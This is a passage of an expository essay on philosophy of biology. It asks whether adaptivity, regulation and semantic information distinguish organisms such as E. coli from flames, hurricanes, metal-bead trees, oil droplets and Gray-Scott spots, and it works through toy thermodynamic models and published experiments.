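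Organisms can also differ greatly from one another, even if a sharp line separates them from storms. Two cells might make all their own parts, yet one might die at the first change in temperature while the other adjusts its chemistry and survives. We can't tell from self-production alone which of them can respond to danger.

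## Does adaptivity exclude flames and hurricanes?

In 2005, Di Paolo argued that self-production cannot explain how things go well or badly for an organism while it is alive. A system either keeps producing itself or stops, so the only norm that follows from self-production is to stay alive. A sick or starving cell meets this norm as fully as a healthy one until it dies. Two patches of sugar would also be equally good for a bacterium if each had enough to keep it going, yet bacteria swim from the poorer patch to the richer one. Di Paolo concluded that sense-making requires adaptivity as well as self-production.

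Some chemical systems produce themselves but are not adaptive. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson describes vesicles (small fluid-filled bubbles) that catalyse the production of their own membranes and mend breaks in them. They have no internal metabolism and cannot adjust how they interact with their surroundings. Thompson accepts that they produce themselves in a minimal sense, but does not think this is enough to make them alive.

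### Robustness and adaptivity

Di Paolo defines adaptivity in terms of viability, the range of states in which a system can continue to exist. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When it is close enough to the edge of its viable range, it distinguishes tendencies that would take it to the edge from those that would take it away, and acts on them accordingly. It reverses the dangerous tendencies or makes them less dangerous, so that it does not reach the edge while still heading outwards.

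The definition concerns tendencies as well as states. Suppose a type of cell dies above 40 °C, and two such cells are at 38 °C, one warming and the other cooling. Both are in the same state, but only the warming cell is in danger. Adaptive cells would respond differently in the two cases.

Robustness is the ability to survive disturbances by whatever means. A sailing boat's heavy keel rolls it back upright after a gust, unless the boat has leaned far enough to capsize. A sailor who feels the boat leaning further and further can let out the sail before it reaches that point. The keel alone makes the boat robust, but adaptivity requires something that, like the sailor, senses the trend and responds to it. According to Di Paolo, a self-producing system has some robustness but need not be adaptive.

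### How a bacterium finds sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments driven by motors in the cell's surface. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a random new direction.

The bacterium detects whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it moves. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises and tumbles when the concentration falls. Over many runs and tumbles, it travels towards the sugar, even though it cannot steer.

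*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) describes the mechanism. Receptors on the cell's surface hold a protein called CheY. When a change in the surroundings activates a receptor, CheY gains a phosphate group, detaches from the receptor and binds to a motor, which reverses direction. The cell's metabolism builds these parts and supplies their energy, but when the motor reverses depends on what the receptors detect, not on metabolism.

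The receptors detect sugar outside the cell, though, rather than how close the cell is to starving. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* will swim towards some sugars that it cannot use. On a strict reading of Di Paolo's definition, a bacterium doing this is not responding to its own viability. It seems more reasonable to say that the bacterium detects its prospects indirectly, because more sugar usually means a better chance of survival, and can therefore make mistakes.

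### Switching between ways of staying in existence

Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, similarly distinguishes two kinds of self-maintenance. A candle flame is simply self-maintaining, and has no other process available when the wax is running out. A bacterium is "recursively" self-maintaining because it also keeps up its ability to maintain itself when conditions change, by switching between swimming and tumbling.

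For Bickhard, whatever helps to keep a system far from equilibrium serves a function. The flame's heat therefore has a function for the flame, and Bickhard does not conclude that the flame lacks norms altogether. Switching makes the bacterium more autonomous than the flame, but a system can have functions without it.

Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, adopt Di Paolo's definition and ask what a system must contain to satisfy it. They require a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. A cell must build this subsystem, but the subsystem must be able to change state without a matching change in the processes that build the cell. Otherwise, they argue, nothing in the cell could detect a tendency and compensate for it, because the detector would be part of the process that was going wrong.

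Barandiaran and Moreno's example of purely internal regulation is the lac operon, a group of genes that lets *E. coli* digest lactose. The bacterium normally lives on glucose, and these genes stay largely inactive. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, the cell switches them on and digests lactose instead. Barandiaran and Moreno call this adaptive but not agency, because the changes are mainly inside the cell. They count swimming towards sugar as agency because it changes the cell's relation to its surroundings.

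They explicitly exclude candles and hurricanes because these "cannot really 'do' anything" to compensate for new conditions and survive only as long as their structure can absorb the disturbance.

### A toy model of a flame

A flame does recover from small disturbances, so it may seem unfair to say that it does nothing. We can see how it recovers in a model with a single variable, T, the flame's temperature in degrees above room temperature:

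C dT/dt = G(T) − hT

G(T) is the heat that burning produces each second, hT is the heat that escapes each second, and C is the heat needed to warm the flame by one degree. The flame warms when G(T) is greater than hT.

Suppose burning produces no heat below 600 degrees. Between 600 and 1,000 degrees, G rises steadily from 0 to 72 watts, the output of a typical candle. Above 1,000 degrees, G stays at 72 watts because the supply of wax vapour limits it. Let h be 0.06 watts per degree and C be 0.006 joules per degree. All these numbers except the 72 watts are illustrative.

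Heat gain and heat loss balance at three temperatures. At 0 degrees there is no flame. At 900 degrees both are 54 watts, but this balance is unstable. At 1,200 degrees, the normal burning state, both are 72 watts.

If a brief draught cools the flame to 1,100 degrees, burning still produces 72 watts but only 66 escape. The surplus warms the flame, and within 0.3 seconds it is about 5 degrees below its temperature before the draught. If the draught cools it to 850 degrees, burning produces 45 watts but 51 escape, so the flame keeps cooling and goes out. The extinction threshold is 900 degrees.

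A steady draught increases h, which lowers the burning temperature and raises the threshold:

| Heat loss (watts per degree) | Burning temperature | Extinction threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 1,200 | 900 |
| 0.066 | 1,091 | 947 |
| 0.072 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.075 | None | Goes out from any temperature |

The flame is robust, since it survives a draught that increases heat loss by 10%. But it follows the same equation near the extinction threshold as far from it. At 1,100 degrees in still air, it warms at the same rate whether a passing draught has just cooled it or someone has just lit it. Nothing in the flame registers that it is approaching extinction. *Living systems* points out that we do not describe a candle flame as burning wax in order to preserve itself, and the model is a good reason not to.

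To be adaptive, the flame would need a part that detected the fall in temperature and changed one of the quantities in the equation. If heat loss rose to 0.075 watts per degree, the flame would normally go out. A detector could prevent this by increasing the fuel supply enough to raise G by 25%, which would return the burning temperature to 1,200 degrees and the threshold to 900. It would have a little over 0.2 seconds to act before the flame cooled too far for the extra fuel to save it.

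An engineer could build a gas burner that worked like this, but the flame would do nothing to make or repair the detector. The burner would regulate the flame as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, for the benefit of whoever installed it. For the flame to be adaptive in its own right, its activity would also have to maintain the detector and the fuel valve.

### Steering and strength in hurricanes

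A hurricane's wind speed returns to balance in much the same way, without the storm needing to detect anything. As the wind strengthens, the energy lost to friction grows faster than the energy supplied by the sea. If the wind in a steady storm becomes 10% stronger, the supply rises by 10% but the loss rises by 33%, so the wind slows down again. If it becomes 10% weaker, the supply falls by 10% and the loss by 27%, so the wind picks up.

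A hurricane's path gives a better comparison with the bacterium, since a hurricane that could stay over warm water would last much longer. But the surrounding winds largely determine where it goes. Even without them, a hurricane tends to drift west and towards the nearer pole at one or two metres per second, because the effect of the Earth's rotation changes with latitude. The drift towards the pole generally takes it to colder water, where it weakens.

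A weakening storm often changes course because it becomes shallower, which gives winds closer to the surface more influence on it. Those winds may carry it towards cold water or land as easily as towards a warm sea, even though the turn could look like a response to danger. The change of course could count as adaptive only if it depended on which direction offered the storm a better chance of lasting.

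Hurricanes can also change their structure. A second ring of thunderstorms sometimes forms outside the eyewall and cuts off the eyewall's supply of moist air. The old eyewall collapses and the new ring replaces it, usually leaving the storm with a larger eye. This is probably the closest a hurricane comes to Bickhard's switching between processes. However, it tends to happen in storms that are already strong, it weakens them for a while, and no part of the storm starts it in response to the old eyewall's impending failure.

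### Is any negative feedback a form of regulation?

Someone could object that regulation is just another name for negative feedback, which flames and hurricanes both have. If a disturbance produces an effect that opposes it, we can always say the system has corrected itself. Even a chemical mixture at equilibrium shifts to counteract a change in temperature or pressure.

Defenders of adaptivity reply that regulation must change the system's own parameters in response to a detected tendency. The flame's return to 1,200 degrees does not meet this requirement, because G and h stay the same throughout. A candle flame trimming its wick is a harder case, since burning away the excess alters the flame's own fuel supply. But the flame trims the wick whether or not it is in danger of going out, and in a cooling draught it melts less wax when it would need more.

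Bich and colleagues turn the reply into five requirements:

1. The system produces the regulatory subsystem itself.
2. That subsystem operates on its own timescale, decoupled from the processes it regulates.
3. A specific change inside or outside the system activates it, rather than a change in the amount of its components.
4. It switches the system between different ways of running.
5. The new way of running copes with the new conditions.

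These requirements exclude much of what biologists call regulation. In many cells, for example, the final product of a chain of reactions blocks the first enzyme in the chain, so production slows when the product is plentiful. Bich and colleagues call this a borderline case but classify it as stability, because the amount of product and the activity of the enzyme directly determine each other. CheY meets the requirements because its effect on the motor depends on its change of form, not on its amount.

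These requirements have a justification besides excluding flames. In a network without a dedicated regulator, a correction has to spread through many local interactions. As the network grows, this takes longer, and matching the response to each kind of disturbance becomes harder. A separate subsystem can respond quickly to a particular threat, and evolution can modify it without rebuilding the metabolism.

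A harder problem is that what counts as a parameter depends on how we describe the system. If we added the fuel valve to the toy model as a second variable, the enlarged system would have two equations instead of one and would again follow fixed rules. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) generalises the point, quoting the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A device that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if its rule has to change. We have to choose which kinds of change count before we can say whether a system is adaptive.

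This shows that the mathematics alone cannot establish whether a system has a separate regulator, but an experimenter can often check by trying to remove it. *E. coli* without CheY still grows in a rich broth and still swims, but it hardly ever tumbles and cannot follow a sugar gradient. No one could do the same to the toy flame, because its recovery depends on heat loss increasing with temperature, and without that increase the burning state would disappear too.

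Some cases near the line are still unclear. The chemist Tibor Gánti designed a hypothetical minimal cell, the chemoton, from three linked chemical cycles that build its metabolism, its membrane and its template molecules. The templates copy themselves only above a certain concentration of ingredients. Gánti and Di Paolo thought this might be the beginning of regulation, whereas Bich and colleagues think it only delays one of the cycles. Flames and hurricanes are less doubtful because they lack even this partial separation.

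A bigger problem with making adaptivity a condition of life is that some living things barely meet it. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside the cells of certain insects, where conditions hardly vary, and has lost most of its means of adjusting to change. Barandiaran and Moreno treat it as alive but not as an adaptive agent. If sense-making requires adaptivity, *Buchnera* does little or no sense-making, and being alive is not quite enough for even a minimal mind.

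### Anticipation and selection among options

Recent writers disagree about whether to require more than this. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) require less, proposing that anything able to maintain itself and reproduce is at least a candidate for having goals. Their test is to imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment. A beehive would survive the move, but a kidney would die unless a surgeon reconnected it.

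Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, which may be wise. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm, calm sea might do better than the kidney, although it still would not reproduce. A lit candle would burn in most parts of a room and could light other candles.

Most of the other accounts are stricter. *A Matter of Time* rejects stable behaviour as a sign of agency because flames, hurricanes and thermostats all show it. An agent must also adjust its interactions with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, using an organisation it maintains itself. Anticipation does not require a separate part that makes predictions. Processes that run at different speeds may be enough, if traces of past conditions affect what the system does before a disturbance has taken full effect.

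According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), an agent needs higher-level dynamics distinct from those of both its body and its environment. The higher level moves between discrete states, while the physical level changes continuously. The flame's temperature summarises the motion of many molecules, but it also changes continuously, so the toy flame would presumably not qualify as an agent.

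Other accounts focus on selection. *From Negentropy to Norms* counts something as an action only if the agent could select it as a means of maintaining or improving its own regulated integrity. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires an agent to have five elements, each at least in part: a standing intent, perception of its situation, appraisal of what is significant, selection within constraints, and revision in response to feedback. Neither a flame nor a hurricane has options that it could compare and select from.

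These stricter conditions exclude flames and hurricanes more easily than adaptivity does, but they may also exclude bacteria. Lundh reports that Bickhard thinks a bacterium's surroundings merely trigger its swimming or tumbling. A frog that could catch either a fly or a worm has two options at once and selects between them. If agency requires this kind of selection, that requirement separates frogs from both bacteria and storms, and we still need adaptivity to distinguish bacteria from storms.

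## Do other non-living dissipative structures adapt or pursue goals?

Flames and hurricanes may be easy cases, because a flame stays on its wick and a hurricane goes mostly where the surrounding winds take it. Other non-living dissipative structures move towards the energy that maintains them, re-form after damage, or change their motion when something disturbs a neighbour. Some researchers conclude that purposive behaviour began in such systems, before life existed.

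### Trees of metal beads

The physical chemist Dilip Kondepudi and his colleagues study metal beads, each 4 millimetres across, in a dish of shallow oil. An electrode hangs about 5 centimetres above the oil, and a metal ring in the dish is grounded. When the researchers apply 15,000 to 30,000 volts, charge collects on the oil's surface. The beads join into branching chains, which the group calls "trees", and these conduct the charge to the ring. The trees sway, travel along the ring, and last only while charge keeps arriving.

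The rate of entropy production is VI/T, as in any resistor. Voltage and temperature hardly change during a trial, so the current is a direct measure of dissipation.

Kondepudi and colleagues report several kinds of lifelike behaviour. If someone breaks up the trees with an insulating rod, the beads form new ones, often with different shapes, that carry about the same current. A tree laid out by hand with many small branches stretches into a longer, less branched one, which raises the current. A tree that starts in a region with little charge crosses the dish to a region with more. The group compares this to foraging.

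De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, write that entropy production rises dramatically when trees form. But in one test they mention, a tree added only about 0.2 microamps, or 2%, to a current of 10.5 microamps. Most of the current reached the ground through the air and oil without any tree.

The same article asks why a tree keeps swinging from side to side when it could rest near the electrode, where the most charge arrives. The proposed explanation is that the tree drains the oil around it faster than the electrode can replace the charge. Richer regions on either side then attract the tree, and it drains those in turn. De Bari and colleagues modelled the tip of the tree as a single bead moving along a line. The charge y_i at each point x_i changes at the rate

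dy_i/dt = σ(C_i − y_i) − c₁y_i / ((x_i − x_b)² + c₂)

The first term is the supply of charge, which slows as y_i approaches its maximum, C_i. The second term is the drain, which is greatest at the bead's position, x_b. The constant σ sets the speed of supply, c₁ sets the bead's conductivity, and c₂ limits how fast the bead can drain any one point.

In several of the simulations, all three constants were 1. A bead that stayed still would then reduce the charge beneath it to 50% of the maximum, while the charge two units away would settle at 83%. A slight push to either side therefore moves the bead towards more charge. Drag from the oil slows the bead, and in the simulations it comes to rest unless the voltage is high enough to keep it swinging.

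The researchers tested this on a real tree by alternating five-minute periods of free swinging with periods in which a magnet held the tree near the electrode. They subtracted an estimate of the current through the air and oil. On average, the tree carried 51% of the maximum recorded current while swinging and 35% while the magnet held it. They ran only four alternations, and the percentages depend on how much current they subtracted.

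In another test, they held the tree at one end of its swing for about 100 seconds and then let go. Its first swing reached 8.3 millimetres per second, compared with 6.8 in later swings, because charge had built up elsewhere while it was held.

De Bari and colleagues interpret the swinging as a tendency towards states that produce more entropy. Their own model gives a simpler explanation, in which the bead moves because charge attracts it, and this movement raises the current. Nothing in the model measures entropy production or responds to it.

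### Two trees that share a supply of charge

Coordination seems to require more than attraction. In a 1984 speech experiment, Kelso and colleagues pushed on a speaker's jaw at unpredictable moments, which stopped the lower lip from rising as far as usual. The upper lip immediately moved to make up the difference, and the speaker completed the word. Movement scientists call this reciprocal compensation.

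De Bari, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures*, looked for the same effect in two five-bead trees in a square dish at 26,000 volts. Each tree had its own grounding electrode so that the researchers could measure the two currents separately. One tree had a magnetic chrome bead at its tip. After a ten-minute warm-up, both trees swung freely for ten minutes. The researchers then raised a magnet under the dish, which held the chrome-tipped tree away from the source of charge for another ten minutes.

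They repeated this with the trees at three distances, four times at each. When the magnet held one tree, the other changed as follows:

| Distance between the trees | Free tree's distance from the source | Size of its swing | Its current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.56 mm less | 0.48 mm more | Rose |
| 5.9 cm | 0.44 mm more | 0.58 mm more | Rose, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| 10 cm | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

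The different distances between the trees serve as a control. The magnet reduced the first tree's current at every distance, but the second tree responded only when it was close enough to draw on the same charge. A computer model with two beads gave a similar pattern for the current. The article reports currents on a standardised scale, so it does not show how much of the lost current the second tree made up.

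De Bari and colleagues say that the trees coordinate because they share a "goal" (their quotation marks) of producing as much entropy as possible. They also cite a simpler model of compensation, a rusty bucket with water flowing through it. Plugging one hole raises the water level, so more water flows out of the others. The trees are more complicated because they move, but the explanation is much the same. When one tree takes less charge, more is left for the other.

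The result still supports the article's more modest conclusion that some compensation in living bodies may need no central controller. But the second tree would respond in the same way to any extra charge, whether or not its neighbour was impaired.

### Floating pellets and swimming droplets

Kondepudi's group has also made moving structures that run on chemical energy. The group floats irregular pellets of benzoquinone, an organic compound, on water in a dish. As a pellet dissolves, it changes the surface tension around it unevenly, which pushes it across the surface. Several pellets tend to gather into a "flock" that moves as a unit, although individual pellets join and leave.

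A flock generally moves to water with less dissolved benzoquinone, where the pellets dissolve faster and produce more entropy. It also moves towards a hot probe and away from a cold one. Kondepudi and colleagues suggest that moving towards heat is functional, because heat probably speeds up dissolving.

Here the apparent goal conflicts with persistence, because the pellets are the flock's fuel as well as its body. The rate of dissolving is proportional to how far the water is from saturation, so a pellet in water at 20% of saturation dissolves twice as fast as one in water at 60%, and lasts about half as long. The flock needs some dissolving to move, so it would not survive as a flock in saturated water. But beyond that minimum, the more it dissipates, the sooner it ends.

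A flock's response to magnets raises a similar problem. The researchers put iron in one pellet and placed a magnet so far above the dish that it barely affected the pellet alone. When other pellets joined it, the whole flock moved under the magnet and stayed there. Kondepudi and colleagues compare this to an animal's sensitivity to weak signals. However, dissolved benzoquinone presumably builds up around a flock that stays in one place, and flocks otherwise tend to move away from such buildup.

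The group found a weaker effect of the same kind in bead trees. In ten trials with a magnet below the dish, too far away to move a chrome bead by itself, chrome beads ended up at an average position of 6.6 in the tree, counting from the ground. In ten trials without the magnet, the average was 5.2. The magnet changed the trees' shape as they formed, but the researchers left the question of whether the new shape helped the trees for later work.

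Oil droplets can also swim. In 2007, Martin Hanczyc and colleagues put droplets containing oleic anhydride into an alkaline solution. Oleic anhydride reacts with water to make a fatty acid, which changes the surface tension and makes the nearby water more acidic. Once the products are unevenly distributed, flows along the droplet's surface drive it forwards. The droplet leaves an acidic trail and moves towards more alkaline water. *Motility at the origin of life* notes that the asymmetry produced by getting rid of waste was essential for this movement.

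In 2010, Lagzi and colleagues made droplets of a different composition that moved towards acid. When the researchers put acid at the exit of a small maze, the droplets took the shortest route to it. The direction of movement in each experiment depends on how the chemicals affect surface tension. The droplets do not have to reach either destination to last, because a droplet that runs out of fuel stops moving but remains a droplet.

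### Spots that follow food

The spots in the Gray-Scott model come closer to behaving for their own sake, because a spot falls apart if its reactions stop. In the simulations described earlier, each spot is a concentration of a chemical, B, that makes more of itself from a food chemical, A. Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Takashi Ikegami used these spots to see how much lifelike behaviour is possible without a membrane or genes.

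In their simulations, a user can add or remove chemicals near a spot with a "virtual pipette". If the user adds food on one side, the spot moves towards it, and if there is a lot of food, the spot divides in two. If the user removes chemicals, the spot moves away, so the user can chase it around the surface. A pipette that comes too close too quickly destroys the spot.

A spot moves because B multiplies faster on the side with more food and decays on the other side, which shifts the spot's centre. This also keeps spots from merging, because each one uses up the food around it and its neighbours grow away from it. When there are too many spots, some die, as *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) also describes.

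An isolated spot in uniform surroundings stays where it is, since it grows equally in all directions. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami got spots to move on their own by making the waste product, P, interfere with the main reaction. They multiplied the reaction rate by

e^(−wp)

where p is the concentration of waste and w is 0.015. The rate falls by half when p reaches about 46, and half of any waste takes about 3,500 time units to disappear. A spot therefore grows away from its own waste and leaves a trail behind it. One simulated spot followed a spiral path, closed itself into an area full of its own waste, and soon disappeared.

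They also produced moving spots by adding a second chemical, C, that multiplies by consuming B:

B + 2C → 3C

C collects on one side of a spot, forming a tail. The spot keeps growing away from the tail, which follows it. The tail is a parasite, since it uses up B without helping the spot chemically. But spots with tails reach empty areas sooner. When they divide, their offspring often have tails too, and a spot without a tail can pick one up from a passing neighbour.

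On an undisturbed surface, spots without tails eventually crowd out those with tails. The researchers then took a surface two units wide and, on its right-hand half only, removed all the food from a randomly chosen square, half a unit wide, every 1,000 time units. A tailed spot travels about 0.4 units in that time, most of the way across a cleared square. Spots with tails persisted on the disturbed half, but spots without tails crowded them out on the other half.

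The tail is probably the best case for function in any of these systems. It remains in the population because it carries spots into empty areas. However, the benefit goes mainly to the population, since the tail is a parasite that feeds on the individual spot.

### When following a gradient destroys the structure

A spot's tendency to spread towards favourable conditions can also destroy it. Bartlett and Bullock (2015), in *Emergence of Competition between Different Dissipative Structures*, simulated Gray-Scott spots in a fluid that could form convection cells. They made the spots' reaction depend on temperature and varied how much heat it gave off or absorbed.

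When the reaction gave off heat, the warmth sped it up, which released more heat. B eventually filled the whole fluid, and the temperature kept rising. When the reaction absorbed a moderate amount of heat, spots persisted mainly near the warm lower edge.

When the reaction absorbed a lot of heat but needed little heat to start, spots spread across the fluid and cooled it so much that most of them died. The cold fluid above the heated lower edge then became unstable, and occasionally a warm plume rose from below. Spots multiplied around the plume, absorbed its heat until it disappeared, and then died out there too. This cycle repeated many times.

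Bartlett and Bullock compare this to organisms that compete for the same food, and it does resemble a population that eats all its prey and then starves. But spreading towards heat does not reliably keep an individual spot in existence, and nothing in the spot restrains its growth when the heat is running out.

In a 2016 follow-up, *A Precarious Existence*, the two researchers combined spots that gave off heat with spots that absorbed it. Either kind of reaction alone led to runaway heating or to patterns that suppressed themselves. Together, the spots survived and kept the fluid's temperature steady and near a suitable level, even when the fluid's edges were too warm or too cold for the spots.

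This is homeostasis, the maintenance of steady internal conditions, and it helps the spots last. Whether it is also adaptivity depends on whether we can separate a regulator from what it regulates. A bacterium can live without CheY, but if we removed one kind of spot, the other would soon disrupt the conditions it needs. The steady temperature comes from a balance between the two processes, and neither contains a part that detects danger.

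### Which conditions do they meet?

None of these structures meets all the conditions:

| Structure | Precarious? | Individuated? | Self-producing? | Adaptive? | Does its apparent goal help it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bead tree | Usually not: a new one forms after a break | Partly: the ring and dish limit it | No: it makes no beads | No | Usually |
| Pellet flock | Usually not: pellets gather again | Mostly, within the dish | No | No | No: it uses up the pellets faster |
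| Oil droplet | No: it outlasts its movement | By surface tension, not by its activity | No: it makes fatty acid, but no oil | No | Makes little difference |
| Gray-Scott spot | Yes, where food is too scarce for a new one to form | Yes | Mostly, but it has no barrier | No separate regulator | Usually, but it can trap itself |
| Two kinds of spots that balance heat | Yes | Each spot is; the pair is not | Mostly, as for single spots | No separate regulator | Yes |

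The bead trees' ability to re-form is the main evidence that they maintain themselves, but the first row implies that it also counts against their being precarious, as it does for convection cells. In both cases the outside supply of energy is enough to produce the pattern again, so the pattern itself does little to ensure that it continues. An organism can heal a wound, but if we take it apart completely, food and warmth will not bring it back.

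The spots do best, and someone who thinks a physical barrier is an arbitrary requirement could count them as self-producing. Kliska and Nehaniv are among those who have reconsidered the emphasis on such boundaries, in *Autocatalysis, Autopoiesis, and the Opportunity Cost of Individuality*.

### The case for goals before life

Kondepudi and Dixon think we misunderstand organisms when we compare them to machines. A machine gets its structure and function from a designer or user, and the entropy it produces is waste. A dissipative structure forms by itself and depends on the processes that produce entropy. Its function comes from the direction in which the system itself tends to develop. In these respects, an organism is more like a bead tree than a car.

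Another argument uses Robert Rosen's concept of fractionability. A system is "fractionable" if we can separate it into parts that each have one fixed function. Bead trees do not seem to be fractionable, because trees with very different shapes carry the same current, and a bead collects charge or passes it on depending on where it is. The iron-bearing pellet works as a "sensor" only as part of a flock.

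According to Kondepudi and colleagues, dissipative structures "come into existence in the service of degrading energy potentials". If something reduces the flow of energy, the structure changes until the flow recovers, which also helps the structure persist because it depends on that flow. On this view, evolution could develop purposive behaviour from physical systems that already moved towards their energy supply, rather than having to invent it, and the bead trees would be a "missing link" between such systems and organisms.

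Rod Swenson and Michael Turvey argued more broadly in 1991 that a system reduces differences in energy by the fastest routes available. Ordered flows often do this faster than disordered ones, as when convection carries more heat than conduction, so they expected order to appear wherever it can. On their account, perception and action continue the same process. An animal that can see food at a distance can reach energy that would otherwise go unused, whereas a whirlwind depends on energy differences in its immediate surroundings.

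The continuity view has the advantage of not requiring goals to appear from nowhere, and it makes predictions that researchers can test in a dish. *Bio-analog dissipative structures and principles of biological behavior* traces similar ideas back to the biologist Erwin Bauer, who thought a physics of life would have to explain intentionality and self-regulation as well as structure.

### Enactivist and organisational replies

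The continuity view relies on a very broad idea of an end. Kondepudi and colleagues call thermodynamics "end-directed" because it predicts a system's final state but not the path to it. But this is also true of a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature. If the coffee has no goal, a predictable end state is not enough for a goal, and defenders of continuity need to rely on the claim that dissipative structures move in ways that sustain them.

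That claim holds for some of the systems but not others. Bead trees generally move to where there is more current to support them, while benzoquinone flocks move to where they will dissolve sooner. The goal in both cases might be more dissipation, but that is different from persistence, which the flocks regularly act against. Swenson and Turvey's principle is also not a general law, and Kondepudi and colleagues are largely agnostic about whether such a principle drives evolution. They also acknowledge that their structures do not reproduce as organisms do.

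Physics explains the trees' movements, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss them. Physics also explains how CheY reverses a bacterium's motor, and bacteria too can follow a gradient that does them no good. A fairer comparison would be how each responds when the richest source of energy is harmful. One could build a dish in which the region with the most charge pulled trees apart. Under the charge model, a tree would go there every time. A bacterium might also go to a harmful energy source at first, but because its receptors are separate from its motors and its metabolism, a mutation could change its response to a harmful substance without changing how it swims or feeds.

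Even enactivists who are sympathetic to the spots make this point about them. *Motility at the origin of life* describes a spot's behaviour as a by-product of its metabolism, whereas most organisms have specialised processes partly detached from metabolism. It calls the lack of such processes an important limitation of the model. It also notes that some single-celled organisms may behave in ways that depend directly on metabolism, so a strict requirement of detachment could exclude some living things. But even these cells usually have distinct parts for movement, while a spot moves only by growing on one side and decaying on the other.

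Some theorists of biological organisation object that simple dissipative structures have no distinct functions. They argue that each chemical either takes part in the reaction or does not, and that removing one may destroy the pattern but cannot adjust it. Froese, Virgo and Ikegami cite the tailed spots as a counterexample. The tail is a separate structure that makes the spot move, and the spot can survive losing it.

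This is a good answer to the claim that removing any part must destroy the whole. It is a less convincing example of regulation, because the tail pushes the spot along at about the same speed whether or not there is food ahead. To regulate the spot's movement, the tail would have to push harder or in another direction when the spot was running short of food.

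## Can the difference be measured?

So far, researchers have had to judge whether a spot's tail regulates anything, or whether a hurricane's eyewall and warm core are one constraint or two. Several have proposed quantities that could replace these judgements with calculations. Most of these quantities measure information, because organisms seem to use information about their surroundings in a way flames and hurricanes do not.

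### Semantic information

Mutual information measures how much we learn about one thing by observing another. If p(x,y) is the probability of finding a system in state x and its surroundings in state y, then

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum covers all pairs of states and is zero if the two are unrelated. It does not measure whether the correlation is useful to the system.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the part of the correlation between a system and its surroundings that the system needs in order to stay in existence. To measure it, they consider many copies of a system, each in its own surroundings. They shuffle the copies among the surroundings and see how much worse the copies are at staying in existence over time. The semantic information is the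 smallest amount of correlation they could keep without changing how well the copies do this.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate this with three thought experiments. Rocks moved to different fields crumble no faster over a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm sea under cool air are about as strong an hour later. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will probably starve if we move them to a random part of the forest. So only the bird has a correlation with its surroundings that is valuable to it.

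They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one contains food, which is 2.32 bits of information. Only 1.37 of those bits are semantic, because the agent can eat from a neighbouring place, so it makes no difference which of the three middle places the food is in.

### A foraging cell and a flame

Suppose sugar is equally likely to be to the left or right of a cell that has enough energy to reach only one side. Its receptors send it the right way 90% of the time, so it has 0.53 bits of information about the sugar and a 90% chance of survival. If we shuffle the receptors' readings among many such cells, survival falls to 50%. Suppose the cell's colour also changes with daylight, which gives it another bit of information. Shuffling the colours doesn't affect survival, so only 0.53 of the cell's 1.53 bits are semantic.

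We can do the same with the toy flame used earlier to explain adaptivity. It burns at 1,200 degrees above room temperature in still air, and at 1,091 degrees in a draught that increases its heat loss by 10%. If half of a large group of candles stand in the draught, each flame's temperature carries one bit about its surroundings. When we shuffle the temperatures among the flames, those in still air return to 1,200 degrees and those in the draught return to 1,091. None goes out, so none of the information is semantic. This is true of any mixture of steady draughts that the toy flame can survive, because it never burns below 1,000 degrees in them and its extinction threshold is never above 1,000 degrees.

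A second version of the measure gives a less clear result. It scrambles the continuing influence of the surroundings instead of the starting correlation. Suppose half the candles stand in a draught that raises heat loss to 0.075 watts per degree, enough to put them out. Scrambling would expose every flame to a rapid random mixture of draught and still air, with an average heat loss of 0.0675 watts per degree. Flames with that heat loss burn steadily at about 1,067 degrees, so nearly all would survive.

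The flames therefore do better when we scramble the draught's influence, which gives the information a negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret negative values as a system misusing its information, like a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. But the draught harms the flames by cooling them, and the calculation alone does not distinguish this physical effect from a misleading signal.

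The measure is also designed to be independent of a system's origin. A gas burner with a sensor that increases the fuel supply in a draught would have semantic information if we counted the burner and flame as one system, even though an engineer built the sensor. Semantic information is therefore closer to adaptivity than to self-production, since a system need not make its own regulator to have it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

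In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated forager that detects food at a distance and turns towards it. They added noise to its sensor and ran 10,000 trials at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then fell sharply.

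Geometry explains the threshold. If the forager detects food at ten times its reach, it will still pick the food up when its aim is off by up to 5.7 degrees. It needs about 5 bits of information about direction to aim that well, and more precision does not help.

Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, argue that using semantic information is one of the most distinctive features of living things. They suggest that hurricanes may maintain themselves without it. But they report thresholds like the forager's in networks of simulated oscillators, so something can have semantic information without being much like an organism.

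### Does a system carry its own past forward?

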